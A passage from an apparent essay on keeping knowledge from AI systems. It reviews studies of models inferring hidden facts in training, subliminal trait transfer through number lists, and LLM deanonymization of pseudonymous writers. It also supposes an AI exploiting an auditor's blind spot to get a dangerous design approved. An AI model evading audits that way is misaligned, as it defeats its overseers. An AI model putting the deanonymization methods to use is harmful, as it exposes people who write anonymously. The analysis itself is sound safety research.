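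When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had worked out. Given a choice between the local food and foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the local food an average probability of 57%. They did both without writing out any reasoning.

Exact distances from three cities are normally enough to locate a place on a map, and the models had thousands of approximate distances. These left almost no uncertainty about the location, so the wrong answers reflect the limits of GPT-3.5.

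Two other tasks resemble the weak clues and the shared secrets from the basement examples. In one, the models trained on individual tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell which with 90% confidence. The models weren't accurate in absolute terms, but for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the probabilities they gave were enough to identify the coin they had trained on. In the other task, each example revealed only whether the sum of several hidden bits was odd or even, which reveals nothing about any single bit. The models still gave the correct bits an average probability of 80%.

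The results were much worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the same documents into a prompt. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden bits. So a developer who screens documents by showing them to a model and asking what they reveal may miss what the model would learn by training on them. The comparison puts prompting at a slight disadvantage, since the models weren't allowed to reason step by step.

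These results matter for aversion because the models were trained only to predict distances, and working out the city's location helped them do that. An AI that refused to think about the city's identity could still have learned it, because training changed its weights before it could refuse.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Its average error on distances was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two models whose designs are secret can't show much about the effect of scale. They also thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together anything dangerous this way, but those models are now long out of date.

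Later evidence from different tasks points the same way. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested whether models notice the hidden structure of a task from feedback. Among models with public weights, those with more parameters noticed it in a larger share of sessions. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 generally noticed it more often, though the models as a group did so less often than people.

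Models can also infer which documents to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to explain later data. It discusses experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that later data had confirmed than from sources it had contradicted. This may limit what developers can achieve by planting false documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried planting them and found that it worked no better than filtering alone.

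### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can pick up traits from training data whose content is unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

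Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same parameters and the teacher's then change by a small amount, d. Let J be the matrix that shows how a small change in the parameters changes the outputs on the training examples. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. One small step of training to match them, with squared error and step size η, moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take the product with d:

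d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

Whether the examples are about cats or numbers, the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer if the examples reveal any difference between student and teacher. If the student had started from different parameters, d would have no particular relevance to it. The argument doesn't guarantee that the student moves far enough for the change to be noticeable. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher whose trait comes from a prompt, since a prompt doesn't change the parameters.

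Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA trains a model efficiently by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a simple correction to them. The correction's *rank* limits how complicated it can be. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B produce 10,000 lists for each animal, discarded any that contained anything besides three-digit numbers and separators, and trained student models on the rest at different ranks.

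The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles. It was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's usual system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but only 12.9% with an empty prompt.

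Neither group showed that a fact, such as a step in a recipe, can pass through lists of numbers. But the numbers passed a filter that allowed only digits and separators, so filtering by content alone can't rule out such effects. Cautious designers could avoid training an information-averse AI on text from a closely related model that has the forbidden knowledge. This route also depends little on how well the student reasons, so a stronger student isn't necessarily more at risk.

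### Working out who wrote a text

People who write online under a false name reveal small facts about themselves, and until recently a skilled investigator needed hours to piece those facts together. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can do it. They tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on the discussion site Hacker News, from a pool of about 89,000 accounts. The researchers knew the correct matches because these people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and they removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

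The table shows the share of people each method found when 99% of the matches it offered were correct:

| Method | People found |
|---|---|
| Older statistical method using 332 fixed attributes | 0.1% |
| Searching for profiles with similar summaries | 4.4% |
| The same search, then a model with low reasoning effort | 36.0% |
| The same search, then a model with high reasoning effort | 45.1% |

The last three methods worked from the same posts, so most of the improvement came from extracting more of the information they contained. D fell while H(X | E) stayed the same. Extra reasoning effort helped only at this strict standard. At 90% precision, both levels of effort found about 55%.

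Another experiment varied the amount of information available. Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two sets, and tried to match the sets using only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision and high reasoning effort, they matched 3.1% of users whose two sets had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose sets shared ten or more. A single shared film may not be enough to identify most people, however good the reasoner is.

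The LinkedIn results probably overstate the danger to someone trying to hide, because people who link their accounts openly may not care much about anonymity. But in a separate test, an AI agent with web access identified an estimated 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted for privacy. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use the same signals a good investigator would, and that the big change is the cost, which was $1 to $4 per profile for their agents. Identifying a pseudonymous writer was often expensive, and it is now much cheaper.

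Models may also pick up signals that people miss. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) gave models short scientific texts and a few candidate authors from the same field, and found that the models could use signs of authorship that human reviewers couldn't reliably detect.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the Reddit user behind 31% of comments with no other context. Claude Opus 5.5 named an author of 43% of recent papers on language processing. These papers all appeared after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised who wrote them. The models named the reviewer for only 1–4% of peer reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated. A reviewer who lets an AI do the writing presumably leaves much less of their own style in the text as evidence of who they are.

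Model size is only a rough guide to how well a model infers personal attributes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were generally better at this, particularly within the Llama-2 and Qwen3 families. But Llama-2-13B did substantially worse than several smaller models, and Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B.

Stronger models generally infer more, and the exceptions mostly come from comparing models of different designs. So if one of today's models fails to answer a forbidden question in a test, the designers can't tell whether the permitted information is not enough to determine the answer or the model is just not good enough to infer it. To claim that a boundary will last, they need an argument about where the information comes from, such as that the key was made by tossing a coin.

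### How good an exclusion has to be

Yudkowsky replies that an exclusion may only need to be good enough for its purpose, which is reasonable when a small leak does little harm. If the designers want to prevent mind crime, the AI can know roughly how many people take the bus, because estimating a passenger count is very unlikely to create a mind that suffers. Similarly, if an AI has picked up a faint idea of its auditors' tastes, the audit is slightly less independent but still worth doing.

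The reply is much weaker when someone with partial knowledge can easily work out the rest. An AI that knows 100 bits of a 128-bit key has only 28 left to find, and an ordinary computer can quickly try all 268 million possibilities. With weapons, how much knowledge is tolerable depends on who is asking. Nine steps out of ten may be useless to a beginner but enough for a chemist who already knows the tenth.

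Even within one purpose, some partial knowledge is more dangerous than the rest. An AI that knew only that an auditor never checks the brakes could get a dangerous design approved. The designers would do better to limit the harm that the AI's knowledge makes possible than to limit the number of bits it has.

A good enough boundary must also hold against the strongest reasoner that will have the information while the secret matters. Suppose working out the secret takes a million times the AI's computing power, and that power doubles every six months. The boundary then lasts about ten years, because twenty doublings multiply the power by about a million. A better method could end it sooner. The AI doesn't have to learn anything new in the meantime, since it or a successor can go back through its old records, as Good's argument implies it should.

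Aversion changes this, though, because an AI that doesn't want an answer won't use its growing abilities to find it. The agents that unmasked Hacker News users, by contrast, were trying to identify them. The good-enough reply is therefore most convincing for facts that take a lot of computation to find, since an AI is very unlikely to factor a 600-digit number by accident. It is less convincing for human psychology or a hidden city, because an AI can learn about those just by getting better at predicting something else.
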